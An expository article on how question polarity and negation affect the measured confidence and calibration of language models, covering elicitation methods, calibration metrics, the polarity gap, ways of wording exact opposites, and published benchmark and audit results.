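# How question polarity and negation distort measured confidence in language models

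## Confidence, calibration and the polarity of a question

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every word that could come next. People who build on these models often want an estimate of how probable it is that a claim is true, a payment is fraudulent or a command is safe to run. That estimate is the model's confidence. Suppose a fact-checking program gives a model a claim and some evidence, asks "Is the claim supported?" and gets a probability of 0.7 for "yes". It then asks "Is the claim not supported?" about the same claim and evidence, and gets 0.6 for "yes". Exactly one of the two statements is true, so the probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.3.

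Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, use these numbers, 0.7 for a claim and 0.6 for its denial, to show what a standard evaluation can miss. A program that accepts every statement with a probability above 0.5 will accept both the claim and its denial. Anyone who treats the two numbers as fair prices for bets is also certain to lose money. They will pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the claim is supported and 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is not, and get back exactly one dollar either way.

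### Three ways of getting a probability out of a model

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The most direct measure of confidence is the token probability, which is the probability the model assigns to "yes" as the next token after a question, divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If "yes" has 0.63, "no" has 0.27 and all other tokens share the remaining 0.10, the result is 0.63 / 0.90 = 0.70. Li and colleagues did this with Qwen3.8-27B, a model whose weights anyone can download, adding together variants such as "Yes" and "yes". The answer words had a median combined probability of 0.968, so the division changed little in most cases.

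The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes the usual correction, which is to take the nth root of the product for an answer of n tokens. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the product is 0.36 and the corrected score is its square root, 0.6.

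Token probabilities are not always available. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, could not get usable ones for DeepSeek's models or OpenAI's GPT-o3. The alternative is verbalized confidence, where the model is prompted to write a probability as a number. This works with any model that produces text, but the numbers are coarse. Li and colleagues collected 960 of them from Qwen3.8-27B and found only eight distinct values, with 0.05 and 0.95 making up 70 percent of the responses.

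The remaining method asks the model about its own answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) first had a model answer a question, such as who was the first president of the United States. A second prompt repeated the question, gave the model's answer as a "proposed answer", and offered two options, (A) True and (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model gives to option (A). For their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, P(True) was reasonably well calibrated when the prompt included worked examples, but without them it was poorly calibrated and mostly near 0.5. Because P(True) is the probability of one answer to a yes/no question, with "True" in place of "yes", it can go wrong in the same way as the fact-checker's 0.7 and 0.6.

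### Calibration and how to measure it

A model is well calibrated when its probabilities match how often its predictions are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each made with confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Accuracy has to match confidence at every other level too. Calibration is a property of groups of predictions, so it can't be judged from a single one.

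One small invented example can illustrate all the usual measures. A model answers 100 yes/no questions. On 50 of them it gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, and "yes" is right 40 times. On the other 50 it gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, and "yes" is right 35 times.

A reliability diagram sorts predictions into bins by their stated probability and plots each bin's average stated probability on the horizontal axis against its observed frequency on the vertical axis. With perfect calibration, every point is on the diagonal. Here one point is at (0.9, 0.8), below the diagonal because the stated probability was too high, and the other is at (0.6, 0.7), above it because the stated probability was too low.

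Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance between the diagram's points and the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions. Here it is 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.7 − 0.6| = 0.10. ECE depends somewhat on how the bins are drawn. Guo and colleagues used bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, so ECE figures from different papers are not strictly comparable.

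Calibration-in-the-large is a cruder check that matters a good deal for polarity. It compares the average stated probability with the overall frequency. The invented model's average is 0.75 and "yes" was right 75 times in 100, so the difference is 0.75 − 0.75 = 0, even though the ECE is 0.10, because the two errors point in opposite directions and cancel. The term comes from medical statistics, where *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) shows how a failure of this kind can affect treatment decisions. It compares two models of heart-disease risk that rank patients about equally well, but one, NICE Framingham, overestimates risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20 percent, NICE Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while the better calibrated model would select 110.

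The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A probability of 0.9 scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. The average score over the 100 invented questions is 0.195, compared with 0.25 for answering 0.5 to every question.

The Brier score is needed because a model can be well calibrated without its confidence being informative. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that a model which always reports its own overall accuracy as its confidence has a calibration error of exactly zero, although that confidence gives no information about any particular answer. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine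 a papal conclave with 100 cardinals and one question about each. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1 percent is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster gives 10 percent to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5 percent to each of the rest. This forecast has a worse calibration error but is far more useful. The Brier score ranks the second forecaster slightly better, at about 0.0085 against 0.0099 for the first.

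Papers also differ in which frequency they compare with confidence. Paleka and colleagues compare the probability of "yes" with how often "yes" is the outcome. Michael and colleagues compare the model's confidence in whichever answer it rates more likely with how often that answer is right. In their tests of 11 models (Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 3.7 and Haiku 3, DeepSeek-R1 and V3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, GPT-o3, GPT-4o, and Llama 3.1 in two sizes), average confidence was 88 percent and accuracy was 79 percent.

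A tilt toward "yes" can be hidden in this second kind of figure. For example, a model might give "yes" a probability of 0.7 for claims that are true 60 percent of the time, and 0.4 for an equal number of claims that are true 30 percent of the time. It overstates "yes" by 0.1 in both groups. When scored by its favoured answers, however, it is overconfident by 0.1 on the first group, where it favours "yes", and underconfident by 0.1 on the second, where it favours "no", so its average overconfidence is zero. Comparing the average probability of "yes" with the share of questions where "yes" was right reveals the tilt.

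All of these measures also depend on how the evaluator obtained the probability. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, scored the same 195 answers by Qwen2.5-7B to trivia questions and got an ECE of 0.497 from verbalized confidence, 0.230 from token probabilities and 0.220 from P(True). A single method can also give very different numbers. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took fixed answers from five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B) and measured each answer's token probability, changing only the text before it. The average probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of their 20 combinations of model and dataset, this change reversed whether token or verbalized confidence had the lower ECE. A calibration figure is therefore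 hard to use without its elicitation method.

### Polarity, the polarity gap and coherence

The polarity of a yes/no question is the choice of which of two opposite outcomes "yes" stands for. "Is the claim supported?" and "Is the claim not supported?" have opposite polarity. Together they form a complement pair, a question and its exact opposite, of which exactly one is true. (Writing an exact opposite is harder than it sounds.) Call the claim A, and let p be the model's probability of "yes" to "Is A true?" and n its probability of "yes" to "Is A not true?". The polarity gap is

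g = p + n − 1.

For the fact-checker, g = 0.7 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.3. A gap of zero means the two answers are consistent. A positive gap means that together they give "yes" too much probability, and a negative gap means they give it too little. When the gap keeps the same sign over many pairs, the model has a yes-lean or a no-lean. The gap does not show which answer is wrong. The true chance might be 0.7, with all the error in the second answer, or 0.4, with all of it in the first, or some other value, with error in both.

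Coherence is the broader requirement that a set of probabilities obey the rules of probability. For a complement pair, the rule is g = 0. Other rules are that the probabilities of three labels, exactly one of which applies, must sum to 1, and that a statement cannot be more probable than something it implies. Matta and colleagues tested a version of the last rule on Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, measuring confidence by how often 16 sampled answers agreed. On 31 percent of two-step questions, confidence was higher for the whole question than for the second step alone with the first step's answer supplied, although the second step alone is easier.

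Coherence can be checked without knowing the facts, which makes it useful, but coherent answers can still carry no information about the items. Li and colleagues give a simple example. Suppose every item has exactly one of three labels, and a model answers 1/3 to every "Is it X?" and 2/3 to every "Is it not X?". Each complement pair sums to 1, and so do the probabilities of the three labels. The answers are perfectly coherent, yet they would be the same if the model had never seen the item. They are also calibrated, since a third of the "Is it X?" statements are true. Only a measure that rewards telling items apart reveals the problem. The Brier score on those statements is 0.22, while answers that matched the labels exactly would score 0.

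A coherent model can also be badly calibrated, for example if it answers p = 0.9 and n = 0.1 about claims that are true half the time. An example of the opposite case, good calibration without coherence, is slightly more complex and uses 100 claims in two equal groups.

| Claims | Share true | p | n | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 | 80% | 0.8 | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| Other 50 | 40% | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

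The answers to "Is A true?" are calibrated in both groups. The answers to "Is A not true?" are also calibrated, because they are all 0.4 and 40 of the 100 negated statements are true. But the two answers don't add up to 1 for any claim, so the model is inconsistent on every one. Calibration studies of each wording would not detect this, and neither would the average gap, which is zero. An evaluator would find the inconsistency only by comparing the answers pair by pair.

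### What one wording cannot show

A model's bias toward "yes" or "no" affects its calibration, but the error may appear only in the wording that wasn't tested. Suppose 60 of 100 claims are true, and the model's probability of "yes" to "Is A true?" averages 0.60. Its calibration-in-the-large is perfect. If its probability of "yes" to "Is A not true?" also averages 0.60, that average is 0.20 too high, because only 40 of the negated statements are true. For the same model and claims, an evaluator who used the first wording would report good calibration, and one who used the second would report a serious bias toward "yes".

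The average gap g is exactly the sum of the two wordings' errors in the large. If f is the share of claims that are true, these errors are (average p) − f for the first wording and (average n) − (1 − f) for the second, so f cancels when they are added. When the average gap is not zero, at least one wording must therefore be miscalibrated. One can establish this without knowing which claims are true, but identifying the miscalibrated wording requires the answers. Scoring a model on both versions uses separate formulas.

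Standard practice does not call for the second wording because, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, the usual metrics need only a confidence and a judgment of whether the answer was right, and one wording supplies both. They found no calibration results in the public reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3. Li and colleagues found that benchmark evaluations of Jev, a model TypeSafe sells to produce probabilities instead of text, scored each question in only one form. When they asked Jev separately about each of three labels, it gave an average probability of 0.380 to statements that are true one time in three. A calibration study of those yes/no questions would reveal the excess, but a study that asked Jev to divide its probability among the three labels would not, because those probabilities always sum to 1.

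*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts from three models, including Claude, with community forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus, using 568 questions and one probability per model for each. All three models put the probability of "yes" too high on average. This could be a yes-lean, which would raise the probability just as much if "yes" meant that the event would not happen, or the models could be overestimating how often such events occur. One probability per question is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

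## Writing a question and its exact opposite

English has several ways to turn "Is A true?" into the second question of a complement pair. Some give an inexact opposite, while others give an exact one that models often answer as if it were a different question.

### Opposites that leave room for a third answer

Logicians call two statements contradictories if exactly one of them must be true. Contraries can't both be true, but they can both be false. For example, *The Forms of Categorical Proposition* (2022) points out that "Ryan is even" and "Ryan is odd" are both false if Ryan is a person. A complement pair must consist of contradictories, but many everyday opposites are only contraries. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) separates "immediate" antonyms, which have nothing between them, from "polar" antonyms, which have degrees between them. "Present"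 and "absent" are immediate antonyms, while "hot" and "cold" are polar.

For any pair of contraries, a coherent model's polarity gap is minus the probability it gives to the middle ground. Suppose a model gives a review a 0.5 chance of being positive, 0.3 of being negative and 0.2 of being neutral. Its answers to "Is the review positive?" and "Is the review negative?" sum to 0.8, so g = −0.2 and the model seems to lean toward "no", although its probabilities are coherent. When at least one statement must be true and both can be, as with "Is some of the cargo damaged?" and "Is some of the cargo undamaged?", the gap is positive and equals the probability that both are true.

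Adding "not" to a statement does not always produce its exact opposite. If half the windows in a house are open, many people would call neither "the windows are open" nor "the windows are not open" true. *Neither True nor False* (2026) gave seven models mixed cases of this kind, and on average they judged both statements neither true nor false in only 5 percent of scenarios. Gemma 2's most frequent pattern, in 68 percent of scenarios, was "neither" for the positive statement and "false" for the negated one. An evaluator who asked only yes/no questions could easily mistake this pattern for a bias toward "no", when the problem is that the two questions are not exact opposites. "Are all the windows open?" and "Is at least one window not open?" would be exact opposites.

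Questions about evidence have the same problem. If a report doesn't mention the parcel, the correct answer is "no" to both "Does the report show that the parcel arrived?" and "Does the report show that the parcel did not arrive?" One remedy is to offer a third answer. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) puts "NOT:" in front of a hypothesis, defines that marker in the prompt, and lets the model answer true, false or unknown. Another remedy is to ask about a pair of statements of which exactly one must be true, as Li and colleagues did with "the label is X" and "the label is not X".

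### Five ways to write the opposite

If the first question is "Is it correct that the parcel arrived by Friday?", its opposite can take five forms.

| Form | Opposite question |
|---|---|
| Inserting "not" | Is it not correct that the parcel arrived by Friday? |
| Opposite adjective | Is it incorrect that the parcel arrived by Friday? |
| "Is it false that" | Is it false that the parcel arrived by Friday? |
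| Negating the proposition | Is it correct that the parcel did not arrive by Friday? |
| Naming the alternatives | Which is correct? (A) The parcel did not arrive by Friday. (B) The parcel arrived by Friday. |

Inserting "not" is the riskiest way to write the opposite question, because "Is it not correct that the parcel arrived on time?" can be a request for agreement, like "Don't you agree...?" Someone who thinks the parcel arrived on time could reasonably say "yes". Daniel Braun's 2025 tests of agreement bias included "don't you agree" wordings.

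An opposite adjective avoids this ambiguity, but it has to be an exact opposite. "Incorrect" is the exact opposite of "correct", but "unlikely" is not the exact opposite of "likely", because an event with a 50 percent chance is neither.

The prefix "Is it false that" works with almost any claim. However, *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) reports that some typed decision models, which choose from fixed options instead of writing text, largely ignore it. The prefix also creates a double negative when the claim already contains "not", as in "Is it false that the parcel did not arrive?"

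Negating the proposition itself usually sounds the most natural, but the position of the "not" can make the sentence ambiguous. "All the parcels did not arrive" can mean that none arrived or that some didn't.

Presenting the two statements as lettered options removes the need for a "yes" answer. The evaluator then swaps the statements between the letters and compares the answers, which tests for a preference for a letter or position rather than a word.

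No form is best for every model. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) compared pairs containing an explicit "not" with pairs of affirmative alternatives. The explicit "not" made the mismatch larger for Qwen and Llama models and smaller for Gemma.

### What the choice of form does to the answers

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) contains the most detailed comparison of forms. Probability operators are words such as "probably", "might" and "must". A typical prompt states that someone will probably be at a party, then asks whether it is true that this person might be there. That inference is valid, but the reverse, from "might" to "probably", is not. The benchmark has 14,320 prompts covering ten valid and three invalid patterns, and 29 models answered each prompt once, with step-by-step reasoning switched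 off where possible.

Every inference appears in both an affirmative and a negated question, giving four combinations, two of which have "yes" as the right answer. Two models' accuracies show why all four are needed.

| Inference and question | Right answer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, affirmative | Yes | 97.7% | 99.7% |
| Valid, negated | No | 76.1% | 16.0% |
| Invalid, affirmative | No | 98.0% | 3.0% |
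| Invalid, negated | Yes | 37.2% | 87.8% |

Hasan and colleagues define bias as average accuracy where "yes" is right minus average accuracy where "no" is right. Bias is −0.20 for Gemma 4 31B and +0.84 for Qwen3 0.6B, which answers "yes" to nearly everything. They define polarity sensitivity as accuracy on affirmative questions minus accuracy on negated ones. Gemma 4 31B scores +0.41 on this measure and Qwen3 0.6B scores about zero. A model that always answers "yes" has a polarity sensitivity of zero, because negating the questions makes as many of its answers wrong as it makes right, so a low value is not evidence that a model understands negation.

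Their third measure, the competence floor, is the lower of the two accuracies used to calculate the bias. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores 0.5. Only nine of the 29 models exceeded 0.5. Gemma 4 31B scored highest, at 0.675, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.642, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.570. Negation isn't the main reason for the low scores. When Hasan and colleagues recomputed the floor from affirmative questions alone, it correlated at 0.90 with the full version, and only ten models exceeded 0.5.

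The benchmark's bias is closely related to the polarity gap. If a model answers only "yes" or "no", and valid and invalid inferences count equally, the bias is the average gap. For Gemma 4 31B, the gap is 0.977 + 0.239 − 1 = +0.22 on valid inferences and 0.020 + 0.372 − 1 = −0.61 on invalid ones, which average to −0.20. The opposite signs are informative. Suppose a model answers the negated question as though the "not" were missing in a share u of cases. Then n = up + (1 − u)(1 − p), and the gap works out to

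g = u(2p − 1).

This error is positive for claims the model believes and negative for claims it rejects, so it averages to zero over a balanced set of claims. Gemma 4 31B's results look like a mixture of this error and a lean toward answering "no". An evaluator who saw only the average would notice the lean but miss the error.

Pooled over all 29 models, the five affirmative wordings gave similar accuracy and the negated ones did not.

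| Negated wording | Accuracy | Accuracy of the affirmative wording |
|---|---|---|
| Is it false that...? | 58.4% | 71.0% |
| Is it not probable that...? | 56.5% | 71.4% |
| Is it incorrect that...? | 56.0% | 69.9% |
| Is it invalid to conclude that...? | 48.8% | 67.6% |
| Does it not follow that...? | 29.2% | 67.7% |

To isolate the effect of "not", Hasan and colleagues also compared "incorrect" and "invalid" with "not correct" and "not valid" on identical content. Accuracy was 52.3 percent with the prefix and 33.6 percent with "not". It fell from 78.5 to 17.5 percent for Sonnet 4.6 and from 78.1 to 20.8 percent for Opus 4.7. Guessing would have given about 50 percent, so these models' errors were systematic. Sonnet 4.6 mostly answered as if the question were "Isn't it correct that...?", and under that reading about 82 percent of its answers would have been right.

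Treating the question as a request for agreement can't be the whole explanation, though. "Is it not probable that...?" can be read the same way, yet models answered it with almost the same accuracy as "Is it incorrect that...?" Hasan and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is specific to putting "not" inside the phrase that introduces the conclusion. Four small models (Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B) did slightly better with "not" than with the prefix.

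The effect of stacked negatives is harder to assess. In one pattern, the affirmative question already contains two negatives, so the negated version has three, as in "Is it false that it is not probable that someone will not be at the party?" Negating the question lowered accuracy by 33.5 points on this pattern, but by 41.7 points on the simple inference from "probably" to "might", which has no other negatives. The drop therefore can't be attributed to stacking. Stacked negatives are still worth avoiding, since a human checker is likely to get them wrong too.

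For pairs like these, "Is it false that...?" is the safest of the tested wordings, even though it led to a 12.5-point drop. The results are for English questions answered without reasoning, and a model that reasons first may do better.

### "Should" and "should not"

A parent in poverty has two job offers, a well-paid one making weapons and a badly paid one that fits the parent's pacifist values. Someone who thinks either choice is acceptable will disagree both that the parent should take the weapons job and that the parent should not take it. The two statements are contraries, and both are false if taking the job is permitted but not required. Rejecting "they should not do X" therefore implies only that X is permitted.

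Two audits from January 2026 scored such rejections as endorsements. In *When Prohibitions Become Permissions*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, including the one about the two job offers. Each model saw a dilemma and a proposal, such as "They should rob the store to pay for the surgery", and had to agree or disagree, 30 times for each combination. A second proposal replaced "should" with "should not", and Elkins and Chun counted disagreement with it as endorsing the robbery. They applied the same rule to 39,975 decisions by 23 models in *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026).

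| Models | Endorsement in the 16-model audit, "should" → "should not" | Endorsement in the 23-model audit, "should" → "should not" |
|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight | 24% → 77% | 29% → 80% |
| US commercial | 25% → 34% | 25% → 40% |
| Chinese commercial | 37% → 21% | 31% → 27% |

In the 16-model audit, the small open-weight models were Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 4B, Granite 3.3 2B and Phi-4-mini. The US group consisted of two versions of Grok 4.1, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The Chinese group consisted of Qwen3-8B, Kimi-K2, GLM-4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

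Under this scoring rule, a respondent that treated every action as optional would go from 0 to 100 percent endorsement without contradicting itself. But this explains little of what the audits found. Elkins and Chun report gaps of −0.54 for the open-weight models, −0.08 for the US models and +0.16 for the Chinese models. A coherent respondent's gap on contraries can be negative but not positive, so treating actions as optional can't explain the +0.16. It could explain the −0.54 only if the open-weight models treated the action as optional in about half of all cases.

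Two annotators read 198 of the responses, including the models' written reasons, and found only one that treated the action as permitted but not required. The scoring rule had counted 102 of the 198 as endorsements, 39 of them wrongly. Of those 39, eight were undecided, five were refusals and one was the case of mere permission. In the other 25, the model gave reasons against the action. It seems to have answered "disagree" to reject the robbery, although the proposal said not to rob. With the human labels, the estimated rate of real endorsement was 34 percent for "should" and 26 percent for "should not", so the overall reversal disappears.

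The coding's figure of one case in 198 probably understates how often permission played a part, because each model had to choose "agree" or "disagree" before giving its reasons and had little occasion to say that either choice was fine. The coding also does not show that the open-weight models were consistent, since their decisions contradicted their reasons in 32 percent of the coded responses, compared with 4.5 percent for the US models and 3 percent for the Chinese ones. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* reports no human coding, so its 80 percent is best treated as an upper bound.

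The most dramatic numbers in the audits, 100 and 97 percent endorsement by open-weight models, come from the compound proposal that the parents should not save their daughter if it means they must rob the store. Rejecting this proposal may express only a wish to save the daughter. Elkins and Chun accept in their revised text that its wording changes more than polarity. They also describe the open-weight models as ignoring negation in a military dilemma, where endorsement of firing on a building was 100 percent under both "should" and "should not". Under their scoring rule, however, these figures mean that the models agreed with firing and disagreed with not firing, which is consistent.

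An evaluator can leave no middle ground between two questions by pairing "Is it permissible to rob the store?" with "Is it impermissible to rob the store?", or "Should they rob the store?" with "Is it false that they should rob the store?"

### What "yes" means after a negative question

People also have trouble with negative questions, like the models that wrote "disagree" and then argued against the robbery. An English speaker who doesn't agree can answer "Do you not agree?" with either "yes" or "no" and mean the same thing. In Japanese, answering a neutral negative question with *hai* ("yes") confirms the negative, meaning "I do not agree". German and French have separate words, *doch* and *si*, for contradicting a negative. If a model's "yes" rate changes when a question is negated or translated, its judgment may have changed, or only its use of "yes".

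Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) found a way to tell these apart in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*. In October 2026 they published 1.1 million replies by eight models to questions about short moral stories in six languages. The models were Mistral Medium 3.5, Qwen3.8-27B, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 luna, and three Claude models (Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5). In the key condition, models had to reply with a sentence beginning with "yes" or "no". The researchers scored each of these replies in two ways. They first applied a fixed rule to the opening word, taking "yes" to affirm the term in the question ("wrong" in "Wasn't that wrong?"). They then used a judge model to determine what the whole sentence asserted.

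The readings of the opening word and of the sentence disagreed on 3.3 percent of replies to plain questions and 31.3 percent of replies to negative questions. The negative wording mostly changed the opening word rather than the judgment in the sentence. Compared story by story, the judgments in the sentences had a median correlation of 0.94 with those the same models gave in free sentences, with no required opening. The correlation between the opening words and the sentences that followed them was 0.67. Three stronger judge configurations checked a sample of the conflicting replies to negative questions and agreed with the sentence reading 93 to 96 percent of the time.

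How the models used "yes" and "no" depended on the language and the construction. The table gives the share of replies, averaged over the eight models, in which "yes" meant that the statement without the "not" was true, or "no" meant that it was false.

| Construction | English | French | German | Japanese | Korean | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't you think that was wrong? | 99% | 97% | 97% | 80% | 77% | 96% |
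| Wasn't that wrong? | 97% | 91% | 58% | not tested | 41% | 21% |
| Do you not agree with that? | 22% | 78% | 59% | 42% | 42% | 47% |

In English alone, the share goes from 99 to 22 percent. The averages also hide differences between models. For the Japanese version of "Do you not oppose that?", Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Qwen3.8-27B mostly used "yes" to mean "I oppose it", while Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 luna and Mistral Medium 3.5 mostly used "yes" to mean "I do not oppose it". So no fixed rule for interpreting "yes" will work for every model, even within one language.

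If an evaluator scores "yes" to "Wasn't that wrong?" as "it was not wrong", these shares take the place of u in the benchmark's formula. With the English figure of 0.97 and a model that is 90 percent sure the act was wrong, g = 0.97 × (2 × 0.9 − 1) = 0.78, which is a large gap for a model that hasn't contradicted itself.

Huang and colleagues recommend either reading the model's whole sentence or naming the alternatives. Reading sentences requires a judge and gives no token probability. When the alternatives are named, the model answers with a single letter that stands for a full statement, such as "I oppose what Elsa did", and the probability of that letter can be measured. Judgments from these letters had a median correlation of 0.92 with those from free sentences, and they remained reliable under negative questions. They were slightly biased toward the alternative listed second and toward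 the one containing the term used in the question, so an evaluator has to vary both the order and the wording.

Replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral letters doesn't remove all bias either. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) used A and B instead in questions about approving or opposing an action, and balanced the letters and their order. GPT-5.6-Luna with reasoning off still favored the affirmative answer by 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1. "Approve" and "oppose" are contraries, since an indifferent person does neither, but an indifferent model forced to choose would pick each about half the time, which adds no bias to Huang's measure.

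### A checklist for accepting a pair

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) accepts a negated question if it is grammatical, unambiguous and keeps the original's meaning under negation. A question and its negation used to measure probabilities need a few more checks.

- Look for a case where both statements are false, such as a neutral review, a half-open set of windows, silent evidence or an optional action. Then look for one where both are true. If either exists, rewrite the pair or add a third answer.
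- Use at most one negative per question, and don't put "not" next to the opening verb. "Is it false that...?" is safer than "Is it not true that...?"
- Keep the facts, dates, instructions and answer format identical in both questions.
- On a sample of items, have the model follow its "yes" or "no" with a full sentence, and check that the two agree. Repeat this for each model and each language.
- If the answers are letters, attach each letter to a complete statement and run both orders.

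## Measuring how far the two answers disagree

The polarity gap between a valid question and its opposite takes one line of arithmetic to compute. Deciding how to collect the answers and which averages to report is harder, because a model can look consistent on one average and badly inconsistent on another.

### Collecting the answers

Each question should go to the model in its own request, because a model that has its first answer in context can make the second consistent with it. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked for the probability that a stock's next daily return would fall in a given range. Putting an event and its complement in the same request made the answers of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, more coherent. Listing all 14 events together removed nearly all of the incoherence. Jev seems to be an exception. When Li and colleagues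 sent it ten related questions in one request, its gap was the same as with ten separate requests.

The rest of the prompt should match the prompt the model will get in actual use. Andrews and Sarkar found that adding an irrelevant remark to every question, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70 percent, made GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities less coherent.

For token probabilities, the evaluator should save the combined probability of "yes" and "no" before dividing by it, as explained below. The stage at which the evaluator records p and n also matters. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) trains a small model to revise another model's forecasts for an event, its complement and related events so that they are consistent with one another. A gap computed after such a revision describes the two models combined.

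### Four statistics

The mean absolute gap is the average of |g| over all pairs, and the mean signed gap is the average of g itself. The same-side rate is the share of pairs in which both answers are above 0.5 or both are below it. Three invented models, with two pairs each, show why any one of these measures alone isn't enough.

| Model | (p, n) for each pair | Mean absolute gap | Mean signed gap | Same-side rate |
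|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.80, 0.30), (0.20, 0.90) | 0.10 | +0.10 | 0% |
| B | (0.80, 0.30), (0.20, 0.70) | 0.10 | 0 | 0% |
| C | (0.55, 0.55), (0.52, 0.58) | 0.10 | +0.10 | 100% |

All three models have the same mean absolute gap. Model A has a steady yes-lean, which subtracting a constant could correct. Model B has no lean, so an evaluator who reported only the signed gap would give it a perfect score. Model C has the same lean as A, but a program that accepts anything above 0.5 would accept both a claim and its denial every time. The same-side rate can also miss large gaps. A pair answered 0.95 and 0.45 has a gap of 0.40 but still counts as consistent. If the program uses a different threshold, the evaluator should count contradictions at that threshold.

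The fourth statistic is the noise floor. Many models give slightly different answers to identical requests, and this alone produces a positive mean absolute gap, since absolute values can't cancel. To estimate how much, Li and colleagues asked each question twice and computed

noise floor = average of |(p₁ − p₂) + (n₁ − n₂)| / √2,

where the subscripts mark the first and second round. The expression between the bars is the first round's gap minus the second round's. It contains the noise from two gaps, which makes it typically √2 times as large as the noise in one, so dividing by √2 gives the mean absolute gap that a perfectly coherent model with the same noise would show. (This is exact if the noise is Gaussian and independent, and approximate otherwise.) If p goes from 0.70 to 0.73 and n from 0.34 to 0.35, the pair contributes 0.04 / 1.41 = 0.028.

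With a larger budget, an evaluator can reduce the effect of noise by averaging many answers to each question before computing the gap. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* gives the example of a model that answers both questions with 0.2 or 0.8 at random. Its average answers are both 0.5 and sum to 1, but the mean absolute gap of individual pairs is 0.3. In practice, noise seems to be a small part of the problem. In tests where the prompt contained the evidence, with 80 answers per question, Llama-3.2-3B had a gap of 0.184 for individual answers and 0.168 for averages. Qwen3-4B gave the same answer all 80 times in those tests, so averaging could not reduce its gap.

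### Jev and Qwen3.8-27B on the same 480 pairs

Li and colleagues applied these statistics to Jev and to Qwen3.8-27B with its reasoning mode off. They used 100 items from ChaosNLI, where the task is to decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral, and 60 from PubMedQA, where passages from a medical paper support "yes", support "no" or leave the question open. They renamed the PubMedQA labels "affirmative", "negative" and "inconclusive" to avoid asking whether the label is "not no". Each item has three possible labels, so the 160 items gave 480 pairs of questions of the form "Is it true that the label is X?" and "Is it true that the label is not X?"

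| | Jev | Qwen, token probabilities | Qwen, verbalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute gap | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Mean signed gap | +0.054 | −0.264 | +0.054 |
| Pairs with a gap above 0.1 in size | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| "Yes" to both questions | 31 pairs | 4 pairs | 47 pairs |
| "No" to both questions | 1 pair | 196 pairs | 10 pairs |
| Same-side rate | 6.7% | 41.7% | 11.9% |

Jev was the most coherent by mean absolute gap. Its signed gap was nearly as large as its absolute gap, so most of its error was in one direction. Qwen's verbalized probabilities had the same signed gap as Jev's but twice the absolute gap, so more of their errors canceled in the signed average.

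The two Qwen columns are more surprising because they come from the same weights and questions, yet the token probabilities have a strong no-lean and the verbalized probabilities have a mild yes-lean. It would be a mistake to report that Qwen3.8-27B "has a no-lean" without naming the readout. A program that thresholds the token probabilities at 0.5 would reject both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 cases.

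Qwen's verbalized gaps were also rarer than Jev's but larger when they occurred, probably because Qwen wrote 0.05 or 0.95 most of the time. If the two answers are 0.05 and 0.95, the gap is zero, but if both are 0.95, it is 0.90.

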